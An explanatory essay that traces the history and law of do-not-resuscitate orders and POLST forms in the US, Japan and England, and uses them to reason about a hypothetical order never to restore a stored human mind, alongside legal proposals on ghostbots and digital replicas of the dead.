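# Do-not-resuscitate orders and POLST forms as models for a do-not-restore order

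## Resuscitation orders, portable orders and stored minds

A do-not-resuscitate (DNR) order is a medical order that tells clinicians not to attempt cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if a patient's heartbeat and breathing stop. CPR means chest compressions and assisted breathing, often with electric shocks. Many hospitals use DNAR, for "do not attempt resuscitation", and British ones use DNACPR, adding "attempt" as a reminder that resuscitation often fails. A POLST form (originally Physician Orders for Life-Sustaining Treatment, now usually Portable Orders) records that order and several others, and travels with a seriously ill or frail person between home, ambulance and hospital.

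Do-not-resuscitate orders and POLST forms are possible models for an order never to run a stored human mind. Nobody needs such an order yet, because no archive of a human mind exists that anyone could run as a person. The medical orders have been used for half a century, but they apply to stored minds only by analogy, and the analogy holds better in some respects than in others.

### Why refusing CPR takes an order

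Doctors ordinarily need permission to treat a patient, but hospital staff will attempt CPR on anyone whose heart stops unless there is an order not to. Each patient's record includes a code status, which is "full code" (attempt CPR) unless such an order exists.

The American Medical Association's *Orders Not to Attempt Resuscitation (DNAR)*, part of its ethical code for doctors, comes with a 1990 report that explains why resuscitation reverses the usual requirement for consent. Doctors presume consent because the patient cannot state a preference at the moment of arrest, and because the patient will certainly die if they don't act at once. The presumption needs both reasons, but only the first applies to a patient stored as a file on a disk, since a delay in restoring the file need not be fatal.

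CPR was originally meant for only some patients. In 1960 Kouwenhoven, Jude and Knickerbocker, at Johns Hopkins, reported that pressing on the closed chest could keep blood moving. Before then, surgeons had to open the chest and work on the heart directly. The Johns Hopkins patients were mostly people whose hearts had stopped under anaesthesia, and about 70 percent of them survived long term. "All that is needed are two hands," the three wrote. Five years later, two of the technique's founders set out principles for its use. The first was that CPR was for patients who were not in the terminal stage of an incurable disease. Used on the dying, it would "at best, return them to the dying state".

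That restriction did not last, as Georgiou and Georgiou (2019) recount in *A critical review of the factors leading to cardiopulmonary resuscitation*. In 1962 the American Heart Association wanted only carefully trained physicians to perform CPR, but by 1973 it was recommending courses for the general public. Seattle had started teaching citizens in 1972 and within a few years had trained an estimated 100,000. The courses concentrated on technique and spent little time on who would benefit. Georgiou and Georgiou accept CPR as the default on the street, where a bystander cannot judge a stranger's prognosis, but they object to extending that default to patients whom doctors have already examined.

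Resuscitation in hospitals had modest results. The American Medical Association's 1990 report cites a review of 13,266 hospital cases from 1960 to 1980, in which 39 percent of patients survived resuscitation and 17 percent left the hospital alive. In a Boston study of 294 resuscitated patients, none of those with metastatic cancer or pneumonia left the hospital alive.

### From purple dots to a statute

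By the late 1960s, medical journals had published reports of what CPR meant for dying patients. One, in the *British Medical Journal* in 1968, described a 68-year-old doctor with terminal cancer whom a hospital team resuscitated repeatedly, against his wishes. Staff who thought CPR pointless for a patient began to avoid it without telling anyone, either by not calling the emergency team or by running a "slow code", a half-hearted attempt for show.

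Hospitals also developed private signals. Burns, in the encyclopedia entry *DNR (Do Not Resuscitate)*, lists purple dots on the medical record, cryptic initials in the chart, and instructions passed by word of mouth from one shift to the next. Because of this secrecy, some patients got CPR they did not want and others went without CPR they would have wanted, and nobody had asked either group about their wishes.

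In 1974 the American Heart Association became the first professional body to propose that doctors write decisions not to resuscitate into the patient's notes and tell the staff. The first hospital policies appeared in print in 1976 and required a written rationale and an advance discussion with the patient or a surrogate (someone legally entitled to decide for a patient who no longer can). McLennan, Bak and Knochel (2025) point out in *Slow Codes are symptomatic of ethically and legally inappropriate CPR policies* that DNR orders, which were meant to allow exceptions to default CPR, also made the default stricter. Once hospitals had a formal way to record exceptions, they required CPR for every patient without one.

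New York turned the practice into law. Until the mid-1980s nobody was sure that DNR orders were legal, and physicians at some New York City hospitals still wrote them secretly. At LaGuardia Hospital in Queens they used removable purple decals, so that no permanent record would remain. A grand jury investigated. Governor Mario Cuomo set up a Task Force on Life and the Law in 1984, and the legislature passed a version of its proposal in 1987. Swidler (2023), in *The Repeal of New York's Do Not Resuscitate Law*, sets out the three situations in which the Task Force thought an order lawful:

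- The patient has capacity and consents.
- The patient lacks capacity and meets certain medical criteria, and a surrogate consents, going by the patient's wishes or, if nobody knows them, the patient's best interests.
- The patient lacks capacity and has no surrogate, and two physicians find that CPR would be futile.

The statute also put in writing the presumption that patients consent to CPR, and people have disagreed ever since about what that implies. Swidler reads it as permission for staff to start CPR without asking, which leaves open whether they must. In *Resuscitating Patient Rights during the Pandemic*, a physician who had interned in New York describes the law as obliging doctors to resuscitate unless the patient or surrogate had agreed otherwise. In 2003 the state's Attorney General concluded that a doctor who wanted to write a do-not-resuscitate order without consent, even on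 grounds of futility, needed a court's approval. Swidler may well be right about the presumption, but the distinction made little practical difference to a doctor who could not write the order.

Some critics reject the default altogether. McLennan and colleagues want hospital policy to let clinicians decide at the time of the arrest whether CPR is appropriate, and they cite a 2012 British evaluation in which CPR was futile or against the patient's interests for 85 percent of those who received it. Swidler gives the opposing case that a physician can never be quite certain CPR would fail, and that orders without consent might become routine and fall disproportionately on poor or minority patients. The default stands for now, and the American Heart Association's *Part 3* (2025), the ethics chapter of its current guidelines, advises that when there is uncertainty clinicians should generally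 start CPR and keep trying to find out what the patient wanted.

### Oregon's pink form

An order in a hospital chart does not help someone who collapses at home. By the 1970s American states had begun to recognise living wills, documents in which people state what treatment they would want if they could no longer say so. A living will is one kind of advance directive. The other kind names someone to make decisions on the patient's behalf, and many documents do both.

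Living wills had a poor record in emergencies. Sabatino and Karp (2011), in *Improving Advanced Illness Care*, give several reasons: the document was often missing when staff needed it, it was too general for the decision at hand, and nobody had turned it into medical orders. Carr and Luth (2017), in *Advance Care Planning*, add that doctors tend to believe withholding CPR carries more legal risk than giving it to someone who had refused it.

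Vandenbroucke (2013), in *Renewing the Conversation*, told a US Senate committee about Max, an Oregon man who had refused heart surgery at around 75 and written an advance directive asking for a natural death. Five years later he collapsed on a golf course. His wife arrived to find an ambulance crew performing CPR. She told them his directive was in her purse and begged them to stop, but they kept going. Vandenbroucke ran the national POLST programme and was arguing for its form, so she had reason to choose a vivid case. But she described the ordinary rule, which required the crew to continue unless they had a medical order to the contrary.

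POLST came out of a similar failure. Patrick Dunn, who chaired the task force behind it, recalled its origin in *Put it in pink if you want it to be followed*, a trade article from about 1998. At a 1990 meeting of Oregon health professionals, staff from long-term care facilities described a man with an advance directive who had gone from their care to a hospital and received treatment that, in retrospect, he had not wanted. Others at the meeting recognised the problem from their own work.

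The task force responded with a sheet of physician's orders, which Oregon introduced in 1991 as the Medical Treatment Cover Sheet. At first it dealt with CPR, but it grew to cover other treatment after ambulance crews pointed out that most of their calls involve people whose hearts are still beating. Its designers made it bright pink so that crews would spot it. They also persuaded the state's board of medical examiners to change the rules of practice so that first responders had to honour a valid order. Statewide use began in 1995, according to *The Expanding Role of Nurse Practitioners* (Tolle, Dotson and Ferrell, 2021).

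Carr and Luth report that some version of POLST was in use or under development in 48 states by 2017. The American Heart Association now calls POLST the best method for documenting wishes about CPR. The United States still has no single form. National POLST (2026), which publishes a model form, warns that the model can be used only in states that have adopted it.

The three documents are easy to confuse, partly because a patient may have all of them.

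| | Living will | DNR order | POLST form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it is for | Any adult, healthy or ill | A patient at medical risk of cardiac arrest, terminally ill or not | A seriously ill or frail person of any age |
| Who signs | The person, in some states with witnesses or a notary | A clinician, normally with the consent of the patient or surrogate | An authorised clinician; in many states the patient or surrogate too |
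| What it tells whom | Tells family and future doctors, in general terms, what treatment the person would want | Tells the clinicians present not to attempt CPR | Tells ambulance crews and clinicians in any setting whether to attempt CPR and how far to go with other treatment |
| Use in an emergency | Needs interpretation first, so crews cannot act on it | Immediate in hospital; outside, most states require a special form or bracelet | Immediate |

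A patient can use a POLST form to request treatment rather than refuse it. National POLST gives the example of a man with early dementia who uses his to ask for CPR and full treatment. The form has force because a clinician has turned the patient's wishes into orders, whether those wishes are to accept or refuse treatment.

### An order never to restore

A mind archive is stored data that someone could, by supposition, use to run a particular mind again. Restoring the mind means running it. The custodian is the person or institution that holds the archive or a copy of it, and a do-not-restore order is an instruction, binding on any custodian, not to restore the mind. All of this is hypothetical for human beings. Nobody knows whether a restored mind would be the same person or a new person with the old one's memories. The order makes sense either way, since someone might object to coming back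 or to having a successor made.

Suppose one company holds a woman's mind archive and a second company holds a copy. She has signed an order that the archive never be run, and she wants the order to hold after her death. Perhaps she agreed to the recording for medical research, or once wanted to return and has changed her mind. Years later, someone at one of the companies is thinking of running it.

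Her position resembles a DNR patient's in two ways. First, like an unconscious patient, she cannot say what she wants when the decision is made, because her archive is inactive. Restoring her to ask would override her refusal. Second, the default is likely to strongly favor intervening. People would mostly make archives in order to restore them, so a custodian with no instructions could easily take the archive's existence as consent. If someone had wanted to return, leaving them in storage would also look like a failure to rescue them.

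That default is a guess about institutions that do not exist. A legislature could instead forbid restoration without recorded consent, which would make a do-not-restore order much less necessary. It could also permit restoration without requiring it, as Swidler thinks the presumption in New York's law does for resuscitation. The history of CPR suggests that a default may take hold before a legislature acts. Resuscitation became the default through training courses and hospital routine, and New York's statute came 27 years after the technique.

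The comparison is also weaker because restoring an archived mind can wait. If somebody maintains the storage, nothing is lost during the hour or the decade it takes to search for an order. Urgency is one of the two reasons for presuming consent to CPR, and without it there is much less of a case for acting first and asking afterwards.

An archive can also be copied. A POLST form may exist in several copies, one at home and others in medical records, but they all concern one body in one place, and whoever reaches that body needs to see only one of them. In the woman's case, two companies each hold a copy of her archive. The first may honour her order scrupulously, but if the second has never seen it, a single employee there can restore her.

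## What makes a refusal binding on others

A person can clearly refuse resuscitation and still receive it, because a wish alone obliges nobody. A refusal binds a stranger who responds to a cardiac arrest only if three conditions are met. There must be evidence of the wish, such as a letter, a remark to a daughter or an advance directive. There must be a valid order, meaning an instruction that meets the law's formal requirements. Whoever receives the order must also have a duty to obey it and some protection from punishment for obeying. Max, the Oregon golfer, met only the first condition, with evidence that was in his wife's purse.

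### Who has to sign

A POLST form begins with a conversation, and National POLST tells clinicians not to hand the form to patients to complete themselves. On its 2025 model form the steps are these:

1. The clinician talks through treatment options and goals with the patient, or with a surrogate if the patient lacks capacity.
2. The patient or surrogate signs a statement that the form is voluntary and that the discussion took place. Surrogates add their name and the authority on which they act, and affirm that the orders follow the patient's known wishes or best interest.
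3. A clinician whom state law authorises signs a separate statement that the orders reflect the patient's known wishes, to the best of the clinician's knowledge. A clinician may give the order verbally and sign afterwards.
4. The clinician dates the form. Without a date nobody could apply the rule that the newest valid form replaces all earlier ones.

The patient and the clinician sign for different reasons. The American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP, 2023) advises its members that an adult with capacity is the only person who can consent to the orders. But the form is not valid without the clinician's signature. A social worker or chaplain may start the conversation but cannot sign in the clinician's place.

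States differ on whether the patient or someone acting for the patient must sign a POLST form. Massachusetts requires a signature from the patient, a health care agent or a guardian, and according to the state's *MassPOLST FAQs*, a guardian needs specific court permission to sign. In Minnesota, the Minnesota Medical Association (2017) strongly recommended a signature from the patient or surrogate but noted that the form did not require one.

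States also differ on which clinicians may sign a POLST form. *Portable Orders for Life-Sustaining Treatment* (2025), a guide from the American Association of Nurse Practitioners, reports that 43 states and the District of Columbia have a POLST programme in law or an officially recognised form. Nurse practitioners may sign in 37 of those jurisdictions. Louisiana accepts only physicians, and Texas has no official statewide form. The association campaigns for wider signing powers, but its survey shows that the same signature can create an order in one state and not in another.

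A refusal depends heavily on a clinician's signature because the clinician vouches for the patient's informed consent, which an ambulance crew has no time to investigate. In its letter *AFL 09-27* (2009), the California Department of Public Health told the facilities it regulates not to treat a POLST form as complete until the physician had obtained informed consent. A crew that finds a completed form can then rely on that consent without having witnessed the conversation.

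### From "may" to "shall"

A valid order does not always bind health care providers. The California Legislature's *Probate Code Section 4781.2* (2023) requires that a provider "shall treat" a person in accordance with the form, unless the care would be medically ineffective or contrary to accepted standards. A physician may also examine the patient and issue a new order that fits the patient's current health and goals. Iowa's statute, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, is weaker. It provides that a provider "may comply" with a form, so the provider can choose whether to follow a valid order.

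A separate California provision, *Probate Code section 4782*, protects a provider who honours a refusal from prosecution, civil liability and professional discipline. The provider must believe in good faith that the decision complies with the law, and must not know that the patient would have decided otherwise in the circumstances.

ACEP warns that some other states have no explicit statutory protection for doctors who follow a POLST form, so those doctors must rely on the common-law defence that they followed accepted practice. ACEP also says that in most states doctors have no legal immunity for following a DNR order inside a hospital, though most follow these orders anyway. The Washington State Board of Nursing's *Does the law provide legal immunity for health care workers* explains that state law protects emergency responders who follow a POLST form, but protects other staff only if the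 form matches an advance directive.

A Washington bill would have closed that gap. According to the Washington House of Representatives' *House Bill Report HB 1724* (2025), the bill would have given immunity to any provider who acted in good faith on a form. This included providers who relied on a form in the state registry without knowing that the patient had revoked it, or on one that later turned out to be invalid. Nobody testified against the bill in committee, but BillTrack50's *WA HB1724* (2025) lists it as dead in March 2026.

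The missing immunity may matter little in practice. The nursing board cites the state's POLST task force as saying that no provider has reported being sued for following a form since Washington adopted them in 2000. American hospitals have had decades to get used to DNR orders, and that habit may now achieve much of what a statute would, but a practice without that history could not rely on it.

### The man with the tattoo

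In the summer of 2017 paramedics brought an unconscious 70-year-old man to a hospital in Miami. He had lung disease, diabetes and a high blood alcohol level, and carried no identification. A tattoo across his chest read "Do Not Resuscitate", with the "Not" underlined and what appeared to be his signature. Staff could not find his relatives or rouse him enough to ask him about it.

The doctors first decided not to honour the tattoo, invoking the principle that one should not choose an irreversible path under uncertainty (Medical Xpress, *US man's tattoo leaves doctors with life-or-death dilemma*, 2017). They were uneasy because the patient had plainly gone to some trouble over it, so they asked for an ethics consultation. Meanwhile, they gave him antibiotics, fluids and drugs to raise his blood pressure (Gizmodo, *Unconscious Patient With 'Do Not Resuscitate' Tattoo Causes Ethical Conundrum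 at Hospital*).

The ethics consultants advised the doctors to honour the tattoo. They thought it most reasonable to infer that the tattoo expressed an authentic preference, and remarked that the law is sometimes "not nimble enough" to support respect for patients, according to the team's account, the University of Miami Miller School of Medicine's *'Do Not Resuscitate' Tattoo Raises Ethical Issues*. The doctors wrote a DNR order. Social workers then obtained a copy of the man's out-of-hospital DNR order, on file with Florida's health department, which matched the tattoo. He died overnight without CPR, according to ECRI (2017), a patient-safety organisation.

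The consultants treated the tattoo as evidence of the patient's wishes, not as an order. The doctors wrote the order, and once it was in the chart, a nurse coming on shift could follow it without having to decide what the tattoo meant.

The doctors had a particular reason for their doubts, a case described in *DNR Tattoos* (Cooper and Aronowitz, 2012). A 59-year-old man had come into hospital for an amputation with "D.N.R." tattooed on his chest. He was awake, so staff asked him about it, and he said he did want resuscitation, though not a prolonged attempt. Years earlier, while drunk, he had lost a poker game to fellow hospital workers, and the tattoo was the forfeit. Staff suggested having it removed, but he declined because he didn't think anyone would take it seriously.

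Critics attacked the Miami team from both sides. A letter to the journal that published the case, *More on an Unconscious Patient with a DNR Tattoo* (Blumenthal, Beamer and colleagues, 2018), called it "most troubling" that the doctors had planned to violate so prominent a wish. ACEP Now's *Do Not Resuscitate Tattoos* (2018) objected to the decision to honour the tattoo, because a tattoo has no witness or notary, does not specify which treatments the person is refusing, and cannot show that the person understood the words. The last objection is serious because, in a survey the article cites, only about half of emergency patients understood "do not resuscitate" correctly. The article also pointed out that people change their minds and that many regret their tattoos.

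In WHYY's *When a tattoo means life or death. Literally*, Kenneth Goodman, the ethicist the doctors consulted, responds to the objection that people change their minds. He argues that a man sees his own chest in the mirror but may never look again at a form in a drawer, so a doctor who takes the form at face value should do the same for the tattoo. This seems right as an argument about evidence, but it doesn't address the complaint that nobody had checked what the man understood when he got the tattoo. Goodman himself does not recommend tattoos. The tattoo matched the Florida form, which vindicated the consultants in this instance, but the only earlier case the team could find was the poker player's.

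The California Legislature's *Probate Code section 4780* allows something that looks rather similar, a medallion engraved with "DNR", to serve as proof of a refusal. The medallion must also carry a patient identification number and a 24-hour telephone number, and its issuer must have an agreement with the state's emergency medical authority. The poker player had the same three letters but no issuer who could tell a crew whether he meant them.

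### Japanese crews and the duty to resuscitate

Japan has no statute that gives a DNR order force outside hospital, and the Fire Service Act of 1948, which governs ambulance crews, does not mention such orders. Kuroda, Ito and Uemura (2024), in *Unwanted cardiopulmonary resuscitation against patients' "Do Not Attempt Resuscitation" orders*, read the Act as requiring crews to start CPR and take the patient to hospital whenever someone calls an ambulance for a cardiac arrest. Crews have a further reason to continue CPR until they reach a doctor, because only a doctor may pronounce death.

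Their review collects three local studies of patients who had orders and whose hearts stopped. In one, 13 of 16 frail patients (81 percent) received CPR. In the city of Sagamihara, 43 of 45 did (96 percent), and in Okayama, 120 of 122 did (98 percent). The studies are small and probably miss people whose families respected the order by not calling an ambulance. Even so, the orders rarely prevented CPR once a crew had arrived.

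The crews often knew about the refusal. In one survey, 60 of 63 emergency technicians who had transported terminal cancer patients with DNR orders said the family had told them of an order during CPR. In another, 155 of 243 technicians admitted that, to comply with the law, they had run a "slow code" of the kind once seen in American hospitals, in which the crew only goes through the motions of resuscitation. A crew that does this believes the family but is protecting itself.

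The missing statute is only part of the explanation. Written proof was also rare, and in one set of 270 cardiac arrests only 15 patients had the document with them. It is also unclear whether every order expressed the patient's own wish. In a study of 447 patients, only about 6 percent had discussed life-sustaining treatment with their doctors, and the doctors generally settled the matter with a spouse or child. A clinical ethics association published a Japanese version of the POLST form in 2015, but Japan's intensive care society discouraged its use, partly because surveys showed that staff misread DNR orders as a reason to withhold other treatment.

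In the absence of a national rule, local medical councils have written policies that let crews stop resuscitation once someone confirms the patient's refusal. Tanabe, Hongo and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation gap in prehospital termination-of-resuscitation policies for out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, surveyed all 791 Japanese fire departments, which run the ambulances, in late 2025. Of the 561 that replied, 265 (47 percent) had such a policy. The departments also reported what had happened during 2024 to patients who had expressed a wish not to receive CPR:

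| | Departments with a policy | Departments without one |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with known transport outcome | 984 | 2,324 |
| Taken to hospital with CPR under way | 456 (46%) | 1,896 (82%) |

The odds that a crew would transport such a patient while performing CPR were about one-sixth as high where a policy existed (adjusted odds ratio 0.17, 95 percent confidence interval 0.09 to 0.30). The adjustment accounts for the likelihood that departments under the same regional council behave alike.

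However, of the 151 departments that had a written policy, at least one relevant patient and usable figures, 78 (52 percent) did not apply the policy at all that year. Some of these had few relevant patients, but 35 had three or more.

Because the survey was cross-sectional, it cannot show that adopting a policy caused the lower rate of CPR. Departments that wrote a policy may already have had closer supervision by doctors, or a local culture more willing to let people die at home. The adjustment did not account for differences between patients. Departments may also have counted refusals differently, since those without a policy recorded one in 5.5 percent of all cardiac arrests and those with a policy in only 2.5 percent. The 52 percent cannot be read as a rate of disobedience, because the survey did not record whether each patient was eligible to have CPR withheld. Many policies exclude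 injuries, drownings, or cases in which the family strongly asks for CPR.

The policies may often go unused partly because patients lack the required document or crews cannot reach the doctor. Of the 57 regional councils with a policy, 34 allowed crews to stop CPR if there was a written document and they also telephoned the patient's own doctor, and 56 gave that doctor the authority to decide. Yet only 21 percent of the patients had a document, and in an earlier survey that Kuroda and colleagues cite, 38 percent of 1,079 technicians had found it hard to reach the doctor while performing CPR. Departments whose policy accepted either a document or a doctor's confirmation applied it in 45 percent of cases on average, compared with 24 percent for those that required both. That difference is consistent with crews continuing CPR when the doctor does not answer, but the comparison covered only 51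 departments and the difference could be due to chance (P = 0.073).

### Orders without the person's agreement

English hospitals have had the opposite problem, with orders that looked valid but did not reflect the patient's wishes. Janet Tracey had lung cancer and a life expectancy of about nine months when she was in a serious road accident in 2011. Doctors in Cambridge placed a DNACPR notice in her file. 39 Essex Chambers' *R (Tracey) v Cambridge University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust & Ors* (2014) describes how they lifted it when her family objected, then made a second one after she had lost capacity. Her family complained that nobody had consulted her, as the Oxford Uehiro Centre explains. They did not dispute the medical judgement that CPR would not help her.

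In June 2014 the Court of Appeal agreed that the failure to consult was unlawful. UK Human Rights Blog's *Do Not Resuscitate notices* (2014) and the Human Rights Law Centre's *Failing to consult patients before imposing a 'do not resuscitate' notice* both trace the ruling to Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. Doctors must presume that they will involve the patient, and need a convincing reason to leave the patient out. This duty to consult does not give the patient a right to insist on CPR.

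The ruling had a wide reach. Law & Religion UK's *Do Not Resuscitate* (2014) quotes Lord Dyson, who cited evidence that 68 percent of the population die in hospital, 80 percent of them with a DNACPR notice in place. On those figures, more than half the population will die with such a notice.

Six years later, the pandemic showed how easily institutions under pressure could skip the consultation. The government asked the Care Quality Commission, England's regulator of health and social care, to investigate reports that doctors were applying DNACPR decisions to whole groups, such as people with learning disabilities. The Commission published its findings in *Protect, respect, connect* (2021). ITV News' *Covid* (2021) reported that 2,048 social care providers replied, and that they counted 508 decisions since 17 March 2020 that had not been agreed in discussion with the person, a relative or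 a carer. The count depends on what the providers knew and were willing to disclose.

Benneyworth, one of the regulator's chief inspectors, wrote in an announcement also titled *Protect, respect, connect* that extreme pressure and fast-changing guidance may have led staff to confuse DNACPR decisions with assessments for intensive care. Patient Safety Learning's *Blanket 'do not resuscitate' orders imposed on English care homes, finds CQC* reports that the investigation also found poor records and little scrutiny of the decisions. Without a written record, it would be hard to establish later whether a conversation had taken place.

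### What the archived woman's order would need

The woman's order that her mind archive never be run is good evidence of her wish because it is specific and signed. But without a law giving it more force, it would have roughly the same standing as the Miami patient's do-not-resuscitate tattoo, and a company that held her archive could reasonably wonder whether she had meant it.

Someone would need the authority to issue her order. Doctors issue DNR orders because hospital staff already act on doctors' orders, but data centre staff do not, so a legislature would have to name an issuer, perhaps a court officer or a licensed professional with no stake in the archive. The issuer should not be the custodian, because a company that could issue do-not-restore orders for the minds it stored might issue them for a whole class of customers once restoring those customers became expensive. Judging by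 the English care homes, this could happen without anyone intending harm.

The issuer would also have to record her capacity and consent. Nobody can check with her later, as staff checked with the poker player, so a record made the day she signed has to show that she had capacity, who explained restoration to her and what she understood by it. It is harder to say whether a surrogate could sign for somebody else's archive. POLST allows surrogates because someone has to decide about a patient who may collapse tomorrow. Nobody has to make such a decision about an inactive archive, so the case for letting a relative refuse on the person's behalf is weaker.

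The duty to honor a refusal would have to fall on every custodian. A rule like Iowa's would leave both companies free to do as they liked. California's duty applies to any health care provider who treats the patient, whoever wrote the form. A similar rule for archives would apply to anyone holding a copy, including a firm that had bought it from a bankrupt competitor. But the rule should not adopt the California provision that lets a doctor replace a POLST order to reflect the patient's current health and goals. An inactive archive has no new goals, so a custodian who claimed to find some would be rewriting the archived person's refusal.

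Legal protection for the company holding her archive matters if the default favors restoration, because relatives who want her back might sue the company for leaving the archive alone, or accuse it of letting her die. California's immunity would cover the company only while it did not know that she would have decided differently, and relatives would quickly tell it that she would have. The law should therefore state that a relative's assertion is not knowledge. It could also follow Washington's failed bill in protecting a company that relied in good faith on an order without knowing that she had revoked it.

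Legal immunity would help only a custodian who wanted to follow the order but feared liability. It would not deter a company that wanted to run the archive for research or profit. Binding that company would require a penalty for ignoring the order. American patients and families have had to seek such penalties by suing over unwanted treatment.

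## Existing and proposed refusals of digital recreation

Companies sell imitations of the dead, though none sells restoration. The genealogy site MyHeritage makes the people in old photographs blink and smile, and by 2022 its customers had animated about 78 million pictures. The app HereAfter AI records people's stories while they are alive and plays them back to relatives who ask it questions. More ambitious services feed a dead person's emails, texts and voicemails into an AI model, which replies much as the person might have. *Governing ghostbots* (Harbinja, Edwards and McVey, 2023) calls all of these ghostbots.

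Existing laws and proposals deal only with imitation, such as a ghostbot made from material a person left behind. Restoration is supposed to bring back a mind with interests of its own, which could be glad or horrified to find itself running. These laws and proposals are still the nearest counterparts to a do-not-restore order, because they concern whether people can refuse in advance certain uses of their data after they die.

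### A "do not bot me" clause

Someone who does not want to become a ghostbot can sign few documents to prevent it. In most legal systems, rights of privacy and reputation end at death. Harbinja and colleagues explain that if a ghostbot told damaging lies about a dead man in Britain, his relatives would have no remedy in privacy, data protection or defamation law. The European Union's data protection regulation lets member states set their own rules for dead people's data. Some have passed laws, but these give rights to the heirs, who may be the people who want a ghostbot. A will can dispose of a house or a copyright, but English law generally does not enforce personal wishes in a will, such as a wish for cremation.

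Their proposed remedy is a "do not bot me" clause. A person would put it in a will, or record the same wish in one of the tools that Facebook, Google and Apple offer for deciding what happens to an account after death. The request would be binding unless honoring it was clearly against the public interest.

Refusals are hard to enforce because an administrator normally carries out a will, and the administrator may also be the heir who wants the ghostbot. Harbinja and colleagues propose putting a duty on the company instead. Refusals would go into a searchable register, which a company would have to check before making a commissioned ghostbot. A company that ignored a refusal could face civil or even criminal penalties. Platforms could also delete a user's data automatically on proof of death, before an administrator could override the instruction.

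The scheme depends on commercial providers, but a friend who has scraped someone's Facebook posts can use free software without checking a register. Platforms in different countries have no shared way of recognising death certificates electronically, which automatic deletion would require. The proposal also leaves open who would run the register, and who would sue if the family were happy with the ghostbot.

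People may not use the register. Morse and Birnhack, whom Harbinja and colleagues cite, found that people say they want their data protected or deleted after death but do not use the tools that platforms already provide. If people neglected the register in the same way, it would miss many of those who would have objected.

This clause is the existing proposal closest to a do-not-restore order, because it is a person's own advance refusal and binds the company that would carry out the recreation. But the clause tries to stop people making something new from material scattered among friends, platforms and data brokers, while a do-not-restore order concerns a file that already exists. In the archived woman's case, only two companies hold that file, so a duty to search a register before running the file would be much easier to enforce.

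A will is a poor place for a do-not-restore order, though. It takes effect at death, and a company that wanted to restore the woman could argue that a person with a working archive has not died. Also, no one has to explain restoration to a person who signs a will, whereas a clinician has to explain the orders on a POLST form.

### The dead-hand objection

*A Right to Be Left Dead* (Bartholomew, 2024) finds that American law treats the dead differently depending on the interest at stake. Protections for dignity and privacy mostly end at death, because courts assume the dead cannot feel embarrassment. Consumer protection continues, because an advertisement with a dead film star can still mislead living buyers. Property passes to heirs, within limits.

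The main objection to giving the dead more than this goes back to Thomas Jefferson, who thought the "dead hand" should not reach far into the affairs of the living. Instructions that outlast their author bind people who had no say in them, and the author can no longer revise them when circumstances change. A right against recreation could also restrict what others may say about the dead, including those who want to correct a flattering reputation.

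Some philosophers reply that the victim is the person who was once alive. Harbinja and colleagues discuss two of them, George Pitcher and Joel Feinberg. On Feinberg's account, someone heavily invested in an outcome that will not happen after their death already has a doomed interest while alive. This requires the odd idea that a later event can make it true that someone was harmed earlier.

The legal scholar Davey avoids the oddity by arguing that people who fear for their privacy after death hold back while they are alive. Bartholomew makes a similar point about ghostbots, that users may stop sharing things online if they have no say in how others will reuse their words. This seems the better reply to Jefferson because it rests on an interest of the living, but it leaves open how long a refusal should last.

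The law also lets people keep some things from those who survive them. President Garfield destroyed large parts of his papers during the 79 days he lived after an assassin shot him in 1881. Supreme Court justices may still destroy theirs. Conti's *Post-Mortem Data Protection in the Digital Age* states that in Germany a person's stated wishes about burial prevail over those of the relatives.

The American rule on stored eggs and sperm may be the most useful precedent for a mind archive. Bartholomew explains that someone can inherit them only with clear proof that the dead person intended to reproduce after death. Silence therefore counts as refusal, the reverse of the rule for CPR. Bartholomew attributes the rule to respect for bodily autonomy, but it also suits a case in which stored material could become a person.

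Bartholomew proposes a narrow right. It would last twenty years, about a generation, so that reanimated stars would not crowd out new performers, and it would cover only people who had commercially exploited their persona while alive. Everyone else's persona would enter the public domain at death, partly so that AI researchers could use the faces and voices of the dead, much as medical schools use cadavers. Bartholomew concedes that this conflicts with the wishes of people who wanted no commercial use before or after death, but argues that the interests of the living usually outweigh such wishes.

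The archived woman never sold her image, so this right would give her nothing. Even a film star would lose it after twenty years, when an archive might still be in perfect condition.

Under current law, even famous people with good lawyers have no guarantee that their refusal will be honored. The comedian Robin Williams, who died in 2014, placed the rights to his image in a trust to keep his name, voice and likeness out of commerce for 25 years, after which the rights pass to a charitable foundation. Bartholomew reports that experts think the plan may not prevent exploitation, because the charity has its own financial duties.

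### Deleting the source material

In *The Law of Digital Resurrection*, Haneman (2025) notes that people who want to avoid digital resurrection have no law to plan their estates around. She proposes a right to delete the data from which someone could build the replica, rather than letting people control the outcome through a will. She thinks existing law is probably sufficient against unauthorised commercial resurrections, so the new right matters mostly for private ones.

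In *When the Dead Text Back*, Peacock (2025) outlines a system in which a fiduciary, someone with a legal duty to act for the dead person, could have that person's data deleted within a twelve-month period. The time limit is a compromise between the interests of the dead and those of society.

Most American states currently follow a model law, the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act, which ranks the possible instructions about an online account:

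1. The user's choice in the platform's own tool, if the platform offers one.
2. The user's will or other estate documents.
3. The platform's terms of service.

Most Americans die without a will, so the terms of service often decide what happens to their data. The act does not require platforms to offer deletion. Bartholomew would amend it to require this, and this part of the proposal would help ordinary users as well as celebrities.

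Effective deletion would remove the need to police what other people build, but copies make it hard to achieve. A post on the security blog flyingpenguin raises the question of which authority would enforce a deletion request against a model trained on computers in twelve countries and stored on satellites. The example is far-fetched, but old messages on a cousin's phone pose much the same problem. A fiduciary who liked the idea of a ghostbot could also let the twelve months pass.

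A do-not-restore order, by contrast, leaves the data in place and forbids one use of it. The woman may have wanted this if she agreed to the recording for medical research. A right of deletion alone would make her choose between ending the research and risking restoration.

### Whom the replica statutes protect

New York was the first American state to pass a law on digital replicas of dead performers. The law took effect in 2021, and Harbinja and colleagues describe it as covering performers and other people whose name, voice or likeness had commercial value when they died. Protection lasted forty years. A successor had to register a claim with the state before enforcing it, and the maker of a performer's replica could avoid liability with a conspicuous disclaimer.

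New York broadened these rules in December 2025. According to Katten's *Fashion and entertainment professionals take note*, anyone using a dead personality's digital replica in an audiovisual work, a sound recording or a live musical performance now needs the heirs' prior consent. The act also includes a new definition of "digital replica" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York State of Mind*, 2026) and amends the definitions of the people it covers (BillTrack50, *NY S08391*, 2025).

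The exceptions are wide and include documentaries, biographical works, news programmes and political campaigns, according to Skadden's *Two Newly Enacted New York Laws Will Regulate Certain AI-Generated Images* (2026). Media companies are liable for publishing an unauthorised replica only if they actually knew of the violation.

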